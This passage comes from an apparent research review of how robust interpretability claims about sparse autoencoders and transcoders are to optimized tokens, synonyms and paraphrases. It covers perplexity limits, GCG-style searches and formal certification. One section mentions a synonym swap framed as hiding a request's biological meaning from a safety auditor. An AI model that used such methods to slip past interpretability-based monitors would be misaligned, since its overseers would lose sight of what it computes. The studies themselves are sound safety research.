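The pairs of complete tokens were probably unusual too, since Jang and colleagues matched them on training rather than on meaning, but most models repeated nearly all of them correctly. The last column is better evidence. The tokenizer never splits these phrases at character boundaries, so the new token sequences were also unfamiliar to the models. Failures still became less common in four of the five models, so an unfamiliar pair is not enough to cause this kind of failure. Jang and colleagues think that incomplete tokens are fragile because a stray byte means little without the right neighbor. However, repeating a phrase is much easier than the tasks most adversarial searches target, and unfamiliar pairs may matter more in harder tasks.

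Jang and colleagues excluded the half of each vocabulary that seemed least trained, because earlier research had found that poorly trained tokens can cause errors by themselves. The bigram limit is most lenient towards rare tokens, which are likely to be poorly trained. The inverse probability of an unseen pair is C(v) + 32,000. If v occurs only 5,000 times in the corpus, this is 37,000, which is below the limit. A text made entirely of unseen pairs could therefore pass if all its tokens were this rare. Probably few tokens are this rare in a trillion tokens of text, but an optimizer needs only a handful to construct such a text.

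The counts are also a better guide to Llama2-7b's training data than to Llama3.1-8b's. Llama2-7b has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the same size as the bigram model's, while Llama3.1-8b has about 128,000. A pair of tokens that is rare in the counts may therefore be a single familiar token for Llama3.1-8b. Llama3.1-8b was also trained on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Llama2-7b, so its training data is more likely to include a pair that is missing from a corpus of one trillion. In Jang and colleagues' results, Llama 3.1's failure rate on the same phrases fell from 48 to 5 percent when only the division into tokens changed. A fair test of the rare-pair explanation would count pairs with the tokenizer of the model under test, ideally in that model's own training data.

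### Beyond adjacent tokens

A bigram model can't measure whether a text makes sense beyond two neighboring tokens. Jurafsky and Martin generated text from a bigram model of Shakespeare and got lines such as "Why dost stand forth thy canopy, forsooth; he is this palpable hit". Most neighboring words fit together, but the line has no overall meaning.

This is a serious limitation for claims about grammar. Suppose someone claims that certain attention heads match verbs to their subjects in grammatical English. A search might return "The keys to the old cabinet is missing", on which the heads do something else. Every pair of adjacent words in that sentence is common, including "cabinet is", so it passes even a strict bigram limit. But it doesn't refute the claim, which covers only grammatical sentences. A neural reference model uses all the preceding words, so it is more likely to give the wrong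 verb a low probability.

A perplexity limit can also reject grammatical sentences. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky gave "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as an example of a grammatical sentence whose word pairs had probably never occurred before. Its perplexity would have been far above the limit if computed from bigram counts of that time. People have quoted the sentence so often since that it would probably pass with counts from the modern web.

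Since the two kinds of reference model make different mistakes, a researcher could require texts to pass both limits. The neural model would exclude many texts that make sense only two tokens at a time, and the bigram model would exclude some of the nonsense that the neural model wrongly rates as likely. The bigram limit would have to be well below 38,276 to contribute much. The researcher would also need to measure how much real text the two limits reject together.

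## An edit budget of one token

A perplexity limit doesn't restrict how far a text can be from a particular sentence, so claims about small changes to that sentence need an edit budget instead. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) allowed a change of one token and measured how it affected the active latents in a sparse autoencoder. They also replaced single words with ordinary synonyms. One optimized token changed the latents far more than a synonym did, but the experiments also differed in how hard the researchers searched.

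### Four kinds of test

Li and colleagues count edits by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-token edits that turn one text into another. If each word is one token, "The train was late" is at distance 1 from both "The train was delayed" and "The train was iterator".

The starting texts included news headlines, snippets of film reviews and sentences about art, most of them between 5 and 30 tokens long. After each text, Li and colleagues added the words "The previous sentence is about" and recorded the latents at the last token, where the model is about to name the topic. They compared two texts x and y by the concept overlap ratio:

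$$\text{overlap}(x, y) = \frac{|I_k(x) \cap I_k(y)|}{k}$$

Here I_k(x) is the set of k latents with the highest activation on x, and k is the number of latents active on the target text. If k is 100 and 70 latents appear in both sets, the overlap is 70 percent.

The tests differ in scope and in the goal of the search. A population-level test covers the whole set of active latents, while an individual-level test covers whether one latent is on or off. The goal of an untargeted search is to move away from the original text's latents, while the goal of a targeted search is to imitate those of a second, unrelated text.

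| | Population level | Individual level |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Lower the overlap with the original | Switch off one of the latents most active on the original, or switch on one of the least active |
| Targeted | Raise the overlap with the unrelated text | Switch on a latent active only on the unrelated text, or switch off one active only on the original |

The search is a version of GCG. Overlap and on/off states change in jumps and have no useful gradient, so the search uses gradients of a smooth substitute, such as the cosine similarity between the latents' raw scores. It then selects candidates by their true overlap or by the rank of the chosen latent. A text of n tokens gets n + 1 searches, one for each position and one for a token added at the end, and the published figures average over all of them. A claim about every text within one edit depends on the worst position, which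 is at least as bad as the average.

### Results for one optimized token

On Gemma 2 9B, one optimized token reduced the overlap with the original text from 100 percent to roughly 20–30 percent. In the headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views", replacing "Depot" with "UITableView", a name from iPhone programming, reduced the overlap to 23.8 percent.

Two unrelated texts already share some active latents, probably in part because every text ends with the same instruction. An earlier version of the paper, *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), gives an average overlap of 31 to 33 percent for unrelated pairs. After a one-token change, a text's active latents therefore overlap with the original set no more than an unrelated text's do.

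In the targeted setting, changing one token nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text. For example, replacing "sales" with "defenses" in "Federated sales decline in August" raised its overlap with a headline about the runner El Guerrouj from 27.1 to 61.3 percent. Li and colleagues used only pairs with a low initial overlap, below 30 percent for most models, which left plenty of room for an increase.

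The targeted search also changed the state of over 60 percent of the individual latents it tried to change, and about 90 percent when the goal was to switch them off. Each of these latents was on for one text and off for the other, so the researchers already knew ordinary text could put it in either state. The untargeted search had no such guarantee. According to the earlier version, it switched off 23 to 34 percent of the strongest latents and never switched on any of the weakest. Li and colleagues think many of the weakest latents are dead, meaning no input activates them.

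They also tried latents with readable labels on Neuronpedia. One responds to words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". In a sentence about a man who "was stabbed several times" and then hurled a radio against a post, replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" switched this latent off at the word "hurled". This refutes the claim that the latent responds to "hurled" in every text within one token of that sentence. But nobody would write "stabbed Mesozoic times", so the edit doesn't refute a claim about ordinary English. The budget doesn't limit how strange the new token may be, and four of the eight replacement tokens that Li and colleagues print for population-level tests are names from software.

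### Whether the model still represents the topic

If the new token changes what the model itself represents, the latents should change too. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the model's activations. Each probe detected one broad property of the texts in a dataset, such as whether a headline was about business or whether a review was positive, and was at least 90 percent accurate on the original texts. When they ran each probe on 600 altered texts, the share in which it missed the property rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues concluded that the altered tokens do not substantially change the model's internal representations.

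The probes support only the weaker conclusion that the broad topic remains detectable. A linear probe measures activations along one direction, and an activation vector in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions, so large changes in other directions would not affect the probe's output. A headline about falling sales and one about falling defenses could both count as business news, but a latent for retail sales should respond only to the first. In all three models, misses rose most for the sentiment probes, and sentiment is also the property that a single word can most easily change.

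The earlier version used a different check, in which the models continued the phrase "The previous sentence is about" and GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the main topic was still the same. It was the same for 94 to 100 percent of the one-token changes. But in one printed example with a slightly longer addition, the search added "differential geometryDegrees" to a sentence about a statue of a civil rights activist, and Gemma then described the sentence as being about differential geometry. In that case, a change to latents for mathematics would accurately reflect the model's state.

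A more informative check would use a separate probe for each latent's label. Changing "sales" to "defenses" might switch off a latent for retail sales, but this is evidence against the latent only if the model's activations still represent retail sales. The researchers could also compare how far the whole activation vector moves after this edit with how far it moves after a synonym swap.

### One ordinary synonym

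For the synonym control, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 versions of each text, replacing one word with a synonym in each version and varying which word it replaced. The table shows averages over these versions. The last column refers to the five latents with the highest activation on the original text.

| Model | Latents in the dictionary | Overlap with the original | Strongest latents switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
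| Gemma 2 2B | 16,000 | 73.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65,000 | 70.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16,000 | 71.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 131,000 | 68.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 66.2% | 0.0% |

One synonym therefore lowers the overlap by about 30 percentage points. Unrelated texts overlap by about a third, so this drop is 40 to 50 percent of the way from an identical set to an unrelated one. Whether it refutes a claim about the set depends on how much change the claim allows. An average synonym doesn't refute the claim that a text keeps at least half its active latents, but one optimized token does. Both edits refute the claim that a text keeps at least 90 percent.

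Under both constraints, these results count against the claim that texts with the same meaning activate the same set of latents. The claim that a single latent stays on fails only when the search may use any token.

Testing this reading requires comparing results from the same setting. The 60 and 90 percent figures come from targeted searches, but Li and colleagues ran the synonym control only in the untargeted setting.

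| Untargeted test | One optimized token | One synonym |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the original | 20–30% | 66–73% |
| Strongest latents switched off | 23–34% | 0.0% |
| Weakest latents switched on | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The relevant contrast for single latents is thus between 0 percent and about 30 percent, much smaller than between 0 and 90. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the figures for optimized tokens in the last two rows come from the earlier version, which tested ten latents per text instead of five. The five strongest latents may be harder to switch off than the next five.

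### Constraint and search effort

The synonym control also differs from the main experiment in search effort. At each position, the untargeted search scored up to 2,000 candidates for overlap, or 1,000 for a single latent, and kept the best one. For a 15-token text, that meant up to 32,000 candidates in the overlap test. The synonym control averaged over 50 unoptimized versions instead of choosing the worst. So the gap between 25 and 70 percent overlap could come from the strangeness of the tokens, the search, or both.

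*Searching for a Search Method* (2020), a benchmark of algorithms for attacking text classifiers, isolates the effect of the search algorithm by comparing algorithms on the same set of permitted texts or with the same number of model queries. A comparison of constraints must instead vary the permitted texts while keeping the algorithm and the number of queries fixed.

An experiment in the earlier version gives a rough answer. Li and colleagues optimized tokens for one model, then inserted them into the same texts for a second model. These tokens are just as strange, but the search that found them never used the second model. The table combines the results for replaced tokens only with the synonym figures.

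| Overlap with the original after replacing one token | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 68.7% | 66.2% |
| Token optimized for the other model | 55.7% | 59.1% |
| Token optimized for this model | 20.2% | 15.4% |

On Gemma, using a strange token instead of a synonym accounts for 13 points of the difference, and optimizing that token for Gemma accounts for another 35. On Llama, the figures are 7 and 44 points. If this comparison is fair, optimization accounts for roughly three quarters of the difference or more. However, the numbers come from two versions of the paper and may not refer to the same texts. Some of the optimization's effect probably transfers between models, in which case strangeness alone accounts for even less.

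The constraint still matters because it limits how much a search can gain. Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows nearly four million replacements in a 15-token text, while the same text might have only a hundred reasonable synonyms. A researcher could test them all and report the lowest overlap. Suppose the overlaps for 50 synonyms are roughly normally distributed, with an average of 70 percent and a standard deviation of 8 points. The lowest would typically be about 52 percent, which would cast much more doubt on the set claim than the average does. Later researchers have searched for the most damaging synonyms in five model families.

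Averaging is not a problem for single latents, because a success rate can't be negative. An average of 0.0 percent therefore means that practically none of the versions switched off a strong latent. If Li and colleagues used 200 texts, 50 versions and five latents, each model had 50,000 trials, and fewer than 25 succeeded if the rate rounds to 0.0 percent. The 50 versions also cover a large share of the available synonyms. This makes the failed search better evidence than most, although it did not use gradients.

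The synonyms are a weaker part of the experiment. The headline "Colgate to cut workforce" has only two words with synonyms, so 50 different versions would need about 25 substitutes for each, and many of those would change the meaning. Loose substitutes could exaggerate how much a true synonym changes the set of active latents. But they make the result for single latents more convincing, because the strong latents stayed active even when the replacement was poor.

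### Strong and weak latents

The result for single latents covers only the strongest five and doesn't extend to the rest. The overlap ratio is an average over single latents. If 100 latents are active and the overlap is 70 percent, then 30 have left the list. Llama's autoencoder is a TopK autoencoder, which keeps only a fixed number of the highest-scoring latents, so a latent that leaves the list switches off. A randomly chosen active latent in Llama therefore has about a one in three chance of switching off when one word is replaced with a synonym.

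The claim that single latents survive synonym substitution thus holds for the strongest latents but fails for many others. The Gemma autoencoders instead give each latent its own threshold, so a latent can leave the top k and still be weakly active. The share of latents that switch off may therefore be smaller than the loss of top-k overlap.

Results on paraphrases support this explanation. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and sorted active latents by how far their scores were above the cutoff. Paraphrasing switched off 94.1 percent of the latents closest to the cutoff and 0.6 percent of those farthest from it. One latent, ranked last of 128 and only 0.022 above the cutoff, fell to rank 155 after a paraphrase. A paraphrase is usually a larger change than replacing one word with a synonym, but the same pattern would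 leave the five strongest latents on while the overlap falls by 30 points.

The number of latents that may be active also matters. When Huang and colleagues raised it from 32 to 128, the average probability that a rare latent stayed on under paraphrase fell from 0.645 to 0.497. Changing the dictionary size moved this probability by less than two points. In Li and colleagues' table, larger dictionaries have slightly lower overlaps, which agrees with Tian and colleagues' finding that latents in larger dictionaries respond less reliably to similar texts. Neither result establishes that size itself is the cause, because larger dictionaries can also differ in how many latents are active.

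A latent can also leave the list when its activation hasn't fallen. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, point out that a TopK autoencoder can't add a latent to a full set without removing another. The overlap ratio imposes a similar limit on every autoencoder, because it compares two lists of equal length. If a synonym adds ten strong latents for a new shade of meaning, ten others drop out of the top k even if their activations are unchanged.

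But displacement can't be the whole explanation. Bolik and colleagues added compatible adjectives to nouns, as in "yellow shovel", and counted how many of the noun's latents switched off. In Gemma 3 270M, whose autoencoder has no fixed number of active latents, adding one to five adjectives typically switched off 20 to 60 percent of them. For lost latents that had been active earlier in the computation, about 80 percent of the scores at the noun were close to zero rather than strongly negative. Many latents therefore seem to switch off because of a small shift near the threshold.

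Another reason for caution about the five strongest latents is that Li and colleagues read them at the word "about", which ends an instruction shared by every text. Some of these latents may respond mainly to the instruction, and no synonym in the sentence before it would switch those off. This can't be true of all of them, since optimized tokens switched off about 30 percent of the strongest latents. A better control would try synonyms on the latents that are active on the original text but not on an unrelated one. Those are more likely to represent what the sentence is about, and optimized tokens switched off about 90 percent of them.

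Even a latent with a clear label may fail this test. Tian and colleagues describe absorption, in which a general latent stays off because a more specific one activates instead. A latent for mathematics might respond to "math" but not to "algebra", so replacing a word with a narrower one could switch off a latent whose label seems to cover both.

### Edit distance and meaning

Li and colleagues limit edits because they have no direct way to measure a change in meaning. They assume that each text x has a true vector of concepts c(x), and that edit distance limits the distance between two such vectors from both sides:

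$$L_1 \cdot d_{\text{edit}}(x, y) \;\le\; d_{\text{meaning}}\big(c(x), c(y)\big) \;\le\; L_2 \cdot d_{\text{edit}}(x, y)$$

L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. If L₂ were small, a single edit could change the meaning only slightly, and any large change in the latents would be a fault.

Negation shows that L₂ can't be small. *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (2018) uses the example "I want some coffee" and "I don't want some coffee". One added word reverses the request, so L₂ has to be at least as large as the distance between wanting coffee and not wanting it. The right-hand inequality can still hold with a constant that large, but it then allows any one-word edit to change the meaning by that much. Some value of L₂ works for any finite collection of texts, provided all distances in meaning are finite, so the assumption is informative only if someone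 can say how large L₂ is.

Synonyms are a problem for the left-hand inequality. If two sentences differ in one word and mean exactly the same thing, their distance in meaning is 0 and their edit distance is 1, so L₁ would have to be 0. Perfect synonyms may be rare, but the inequality also requires a paraphrase with ten edits to differ in meaning from the original by at least ten times L₁. A paraphrase with that many edits can be closer in meaning to the original than a version that only adds "not".

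A researcher who relies on edit distance can mistake a latent's correct response to a negation, such as "The train was not late", for a counterexample.

A latent can also fail in the opposite way, by staying on when an edit removes the property it supposedly detects. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) calls an altered text "obstinate" if its correct label changes but the model's output stays the same, and generates such texts by replacing one word with its antonym. Similarly, a latent that supposedly detects requests for a drink would fail if it stayed on for "I don't want some coffee". An untargeted search can't find this failure because it looks for edits that change the latents. A search for obstinate cases would start from edits that reverse the property named in the latent's label, such as negations and antonyms, and look for latents that stay on.

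## Synonyms and paraphrases as the permitted changes

An edit budget counts a synonym and a negation as equally large changes. To test whether an interpretation depends on meaning or only on wording, a researcher can instead permit only changes that should preserve meaning. Ladner and Althoff (2026) did this with synonyms and paraphrases in five open language models in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They also used formal verification to get guarantees that a failed search can't provide.

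### Replacement networks

Ladner and Althoff study what they call interpretable replacement networks. Researchers train such a network to stand in for a dense part of a model, then use the labels of its active latents to describe what the model is doing. They tested sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A transcoder takes the input of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and predicts the MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders to minimize

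$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 \|z(x)\|_1$$

Here x is the MLP's input, TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction, and z(x) contains the activations of its latents. The first term penalizes prediction errors, and the second keeps most latents at zero.

An autoencoder can reproduce a vector perfectly without showing how the model produced it, while a transcoder has to reproduce what one part of the model does to its input. In a blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoder latents about as easy to interpret as autoencoder latents, with a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 autoencoder latents.

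For both kinds of network, the mechanism claim at stake is that the active latents describe what the model computes.

### Three levels of rewording

Ladner and Althoff took test sentences from Wikipedia articles, chose a target word in each sentence, and recorded the latents at that word. They preferred words with many senses, whose latents should depend heavily on context. Only words before the target can affect its activations, so they limited the synonym swaps to those words.

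- **Minor:** replace one content word with a synonym from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense.
- **Medium:** replace every content word before the target with a WordNet synonym.
- **Major:** have a language model, Gemma 2 2B, rewrite the sentence while keeping the target word.

In one example, the target is "culture" in a sentence about growing a laboratory sample, and a permitted minor change replaces "someone" with "somebody". Few swaps are this harmless. A synonym for the wrong sense of a word changes the meaning, and this can happen at many points in a medium-level change, so readers may not accept all medium-level texts as paraphrases.

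To compare the strongest latents before and after a change, Ladner and Althoff used the Jaccard index, the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The "culture" example compares two sets of eight latents that share three. Together the sets contain 13 different latents, so the index is 3/13, or 0.23. The main experiments use the top 20 latents. If 15 of them stay and five new ones enter, the index is 15/25, or 0.60, although three quarters of the original latents remain.

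The table shows the index for five of the nine networks, averaged over layers, with the worst layer in parentheses.

| Model | Network | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 (0.27) | 0.18 (0.06) | 0.13 (0.05) |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 (0.70) | 0.62 (0.45) | 0.54 (0.38) |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 (0.62) | 0.59 (0.35) | 0.54 (0.33) |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 (0.46) | 0.33 (0.20) | 0.31 (0.20) |
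| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 (0.37) | 0.29 (0.18) | 0.20 (0.12) |

The reductions of 73 and 95 percent that Ladner and Althoff emphasize come from the worst layer of the least stable network, GPT-2's autoencoder. Gemma 2 2B's autoencoder has an average index of 0.78 at the minor level, which means that 17 or 18 of the top 20 latents stay in the top 20. The transcoder is more stable than the autoencoder in GPT-2 but less stable in Gemma, so neither kind is more stable in general.

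### A search between the sentences

The figures in the table come from vectors found by an optimizer, not from reworded sentences. Ladner and Althoff ran each model on the permitted versions of a sentence and recorded the activation vector at the target word. The lowest and highest values of each coordinate define a box that contains all these vectors. An optimizer then moved a vector freely within the box to change as many of the top 20 latents as possible. Almost certainly, no text produces exactly the resulting vector.

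The "culture" example has the same problem. Ladner and Althoff present it as a synonym swap that hides the biological meaning of a request from a safety auditor. But the paper lists the latents at a point the optimizer found in the box, where four biology-related latents had left the top eight. It doesn't list the latents for the sentence with "somebody".

The table therefore refutes the claim that the top latents stay the same throughout the box, but not the claim that they stay the same when someone replaces a word with a synonym. Every actual rewording might have a much higher index than the worst point in the box.

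Tests on actual rewordings suggest a milder problem. In Li and colleagues' synonym control, about 70 percent of the active latents stayed on the list. Huang and colleagues found that in GPT-2, frequently active latents were much more likely to stay active under paraphrase. For latents active at least half the time, the probability was 0.998 in a small autoencoder and 0.956 in a larger one. For those active 0.5 to 5 percent of the time, it was 0.650 and 0.585, respectively. A claim about a rare latent can therefore fail on ordinary paraphrases even if claims about common ones hold.

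### Stability and faithfulness

An interpretation is stable if the same latents are active after a rewording. It is faithful if the active latents describe what the model computes on each text. Neither property implies the other. Ladner and Althoff give the example of a replacement network with biases so large that the same latents are always active. Its Jaccard index is 1 whatever the model does, so it is perfectly stable but doesn't describe what the model computes.

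An unstable interpretation can also be faithful. *ExSum (2022)* gives the example of a decision tree that first checks whether a certain number is above 3. Inputs where that number is 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, where the tree may use completely different information, so correct explanations of the two decisions have to differ.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation method unfaithful if it gives different interpretations for similar inputs that produce similar outputs. A researcher therefore has to check whether the model's output also changed before treating a changed set of latents as evidence against the replacement network.

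Ladner and Althoff report that 21 percent of minor paraphrases changed the model's most likely next token. In those cases, a changed interpretation may correctly reflect a changed computation. Ladner and Althoff consider the model's own fragility a reasonable explanation for much of the instability that remained after they retrained GPT-2's autoencoder.

The 21 percent is only a rough guide to how often the computation changes. A tiny shift can reverse the order of two almost equally likely tokens, and a model can also reach the same top token in a different way. Readers also can't combine this figure with the Jaccard indices, which describe points in a box rather than real paraphrases. A better test would measure the overlap only on paraphrases that hardly affect the model's output probabilities. Low overlap there would be much stronger evidence against the replacement network.

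*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation (2026)* argues for a closer connection between robustness and faithfulness. When several incompatible interpretations fit the same behavior, it argues, requiring robustness should help researchers find the faithful ones. This is plausible where the model itself is stable. But stability alone is a poor training target, because a network can achieve it by activating its latents more indiscriminately.

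Huang and colleagues' results suggest that this may have happened to some extent. They trained autoencoders to keep a text's latents active on its paraphrases, which raised the retention of rare latents on new texts from 0.467 to 0.555 with little effect on reconstruction. In a separate check, overall retention rose from 0.690 to 0.755. But the latents also stayed on more often for mismatched paraphrases, and the gap between matched and mismatched paraphrases grew only from 0.238 to 0.248, so most of the gain was not specific to the text's meaning. Huang and colleagues also note that some rare latents may represent wording, in which case they should switch off when the wording changes.

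### From synonyms to a certificate

To test faithfulness more directly, Ladner and Althoff bound the error of the replacement network. For a transcoder at layer k and a set 𝓗 of possible inputs to the MLP, they look for the smallest δ such that

$$\|\text{MLP}_k(H) - \text{TC}_k(H)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } H \in \mathcal{H}$$

The left side is the largest error in any coordinate. For an autoencoder, the error is the difference between the activation vector and its reconstruction.

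In the ideal version, the set starts as a collection of synonyms. A sentence with ten replaceable words and five options for each has almost ten million versions, too many to run separately. The program instead takes the vectors v₁, v₂, … of the options for one word and forms their convex hull, which contains every weighted average

$$\sum_j w_j v_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

Choosing one point from each word's hull gives a set that contains all ten million sentences.

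The verifier then propagates this set through the network. It can compute the effect of a linear layer exactly, but it has to enclose the output of a nonlinear one. Suppose a unit's input can range from −1 to 3, and the unit outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise. On this range, the output always lies between 0.75x and 0.75x + 0.75. The verifier continues with everything between those two lines, including many values that the unit never produces. The final set may therefore be too large, but it never omits a possible output. If every error in the final set is at most δ, this proves the bound. The program repeats the calculation with different values of δ to find the smallest one it can certify.

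An attack gives a lower bound on the maximum error, because the maximum is at least as large as any error the optimizer finds in the set. For the autoencoder at layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the median sentence had a lower bound of 0.055 and a certified upper bound of 0.225 under minor changes. When the bounds are far apart, either the attack missed larger errors or the verifier included too many impossible values. A verifier's failure to prove a bound does not show that any input in the set exceeds it.

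The attack gives an upper bound on the Jaccard index, and the certificate gives a lower bound. The verifier computes the lowest and highest score that each latent can reach. Suppose only the top two latents count, and A ranges from 5 to 7, B from 3 to 6, C from 2 to 4, and D from 0 to 1. Only B can reach A's lowest score, so A always stays in the top two. Both A and C can reach B's lowest score, so the verifier can't guarantee that B stays. If the original pair was A and B, at least one of them always remains, so the index is at least 1/3.

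### Points that no text produces

Ladner and Althoff could not propagate the synonym hull through the whole model, because the enclosures become too loose and the networks are too large. They certified each layer separately, starting from the box of recorded activations.

The convex hull contains points that no text produces, and the box contains many more. Suppose a sentence has only one permitted variant, whose activation vector differs from the original's in all of GPT-2's 768 coordinates. The hull is the line segment between the two vectors, and only its endpoints come from those texts. The box has 2⁷⁶⁸ corners, about 10²³¹, and only two of them come from those texts.

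In GPT-2's layer 6 autoencoder, about 74 of the 24,576 latents are active on an original sentence, but an average of 8,433 are active somewhere in the box. Even if each variant activated 74 latents that no other variant did, it would take more than 110 variants to activate that many.

A successful certificate still covers every text whose activations lie in the box. But a violation found in the box may not correspond to any text, so it can't refute a claim about rewordings until someone finds a text that produces it.

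Earlier research on text classifiers suggests that mixtures of words are also a poor substitute for real synonyms in training. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on the worst points they could find in synonym hulls in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*. They added a penalty that pushed the search towards single words, since a mixture very probably matches no actual substitution. In one experiment, a heavier penalty raised accuracy under an attack with real synonyms from 61.6 to 78.3 percent. But making the set smaller can exclude too much. *NLP Verification (2024)* reports that methods that approximate a hull from the inside can produce regions with almost no sentences in them.

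At the minor level, the certificate may add little to what Ladner and Althoff could measure directly. They run the model on every variant to build the box, so they could apply the replacement network to the recorded vectors and get the exact worst overlap and error among the variants. Certification would be more useful when there are too many variants to run, but a box built from a sample may not contain the rest.

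### Retraining the autoencoder

Ladner and Althoff also retrained GPT-2's layer 6 autoencoder to reduce the size of the set of possible errors. The certified error bound fell by about 90 percent, but only two or three of the top 20 latents were certain to stay in the top 20, which guarantees a Jaccard index of 0.05 to 0.08.

The certificate compares each latent's lowest score with its rivals' highest scores, even if these occur at different points in the box, so the result doesn't mean that a rewording removes 17 latents. The retrained network also averaged only 13.9 active latents on the original sentences, so a top 20 contains at least six inactive ones on average. For those, the index measures changes in the order of latents that contribute nothing to the interpretation.

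Ladner and Althoff also certified errors for fixed-size boxes, in which every coordinate could change by the same amount. The table shows the median certified error.

| Permitted change per coordinate | Original autoencoder | Retrained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320.4 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

Retraining helped in large boxes but nearly tripled the certified error in the smallest one. In a box that small, the bound should be fairly close to the error on the sentence itself, so the retrained network probably reconstructs real sentences less accurately. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge a loss of accuracy but call it slight. For a claim about ordinary text, though, accuracy on real sentences may matter more than the improvement elsewhere in the box.

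A small reconstruction error also isn't enough to show that the latents describe the model's mechanism. Ladner and Althoff cite a finding that autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different latents. Two such autoencoders could both reconstruct the activations accurately and still lead to different interpretations.

### Certifying one layer at a time

A proof about all synonym combinations would have to follow the original set through every layer. Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each block, meaning one attention layer and the MLP after it, on its own box, then checking that everything one block can output lies inside the next block's box. The current boxes are too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2, and larger boxes weaken the certificates. In the fixed-size tests, a fivefold increase from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the retrained autoencoder's median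 bound from 95 to about 18,000.

Larger rewordings also make it harder to certify which latents are active. The Llama autoencoder keeps at most 32 of its 131,072 latents active. At layer 1, the verifier could not decide whether 5,336 latents would be active under minor changes, and this number rose to 131,037 under major changes. It still certified a median reconstruction error of 1.9 under major changes. A verifier can therefore give a useful bound on a network's error while leaving its interpretation almost completely undetermined.

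Jacovi and Goldberg recommend measuring faithfulness as a matter of degree and for particular groups of inputs, since an interpretation simplifies a model and will always fail somewhere. The bound δ is such a measure, but it describes the worst point in a box, and a researcher interested in typical text might prefer an average.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive an upper bound on a model's average loss. They replace a layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction and measure the model's next-token loss on a sample of text. To this they add the average change in loss that the reconstruction causes, a correction for latents missing from an earlier calibration sample, and a margin for sampling error. For GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, the resulting bound on the original model's loss was lower than the loss of guessing uniformly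 among all tokens. That is a modest standard, but it shows that the reconstructions preserve some of the information the models use to predict text.

Ladner and Althoff found larger errors in later layers, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found the later layers of Llama-3-8B easier to certify. Both findings can be true, because an error near the end of a model passes through fewer layers that could amplify it.

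## Human judgments of plausibility

WordNet synonyms and perplexity limits can both let through texts that readers would reject, so some researchers ask people to judge the texts. Whether a text passes then depends on which question the raters answer and how many of them must agree.

### Four questions for raters

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, use Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" to illustrate the choice of which question to ask human judges. Changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the grammar but keeps the meaning, while changing "summer's" to "winter's" keeps the grammar but changes the meaning. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps both, but a reader may suspect that someone has altered it, because "gonna" and "thee" come from different centuries.

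Whether a text looks suspicious and whether a person could have written it are separate questions, because raters looking for tampering may reject a clumsy sentence that a person wrote. Requiring only that a person could have written the text is also a very weak constraint, since people can write nonsense on request. In an informal experiment in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), people and GPT-5 both wrote grammatical sentences that were as meaningless as possible, such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins".

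Morris and colleagues note that a sentence may look normal in a young child's homework but suspicious in an academic paper. A useful question for human judges therefore specifies a setting, such as messages to a bank.

The question to ask raters depends on the scope of the mechanism claim. If the claim covers paraphrases of a given sentence, raters should judge whether the input keeps that sentence's meaning. If it covers grammatical English, they should judge whether the input is grammatical. For a claim about what people write to a bank, neither judgment is enough, because customers make grammatical mistakes and don't paraphrase a fixed sentence.

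### Resetting thresholds to match raters

Morris and colleagues studied TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two programs that replace words with synonyms until a classifier's prediction changes. The targeted classifiers, such as BERT, predate today's chat models. For each combination of program and dataset, they took 100 successful texts and collected ten answers per text from crowd workers.

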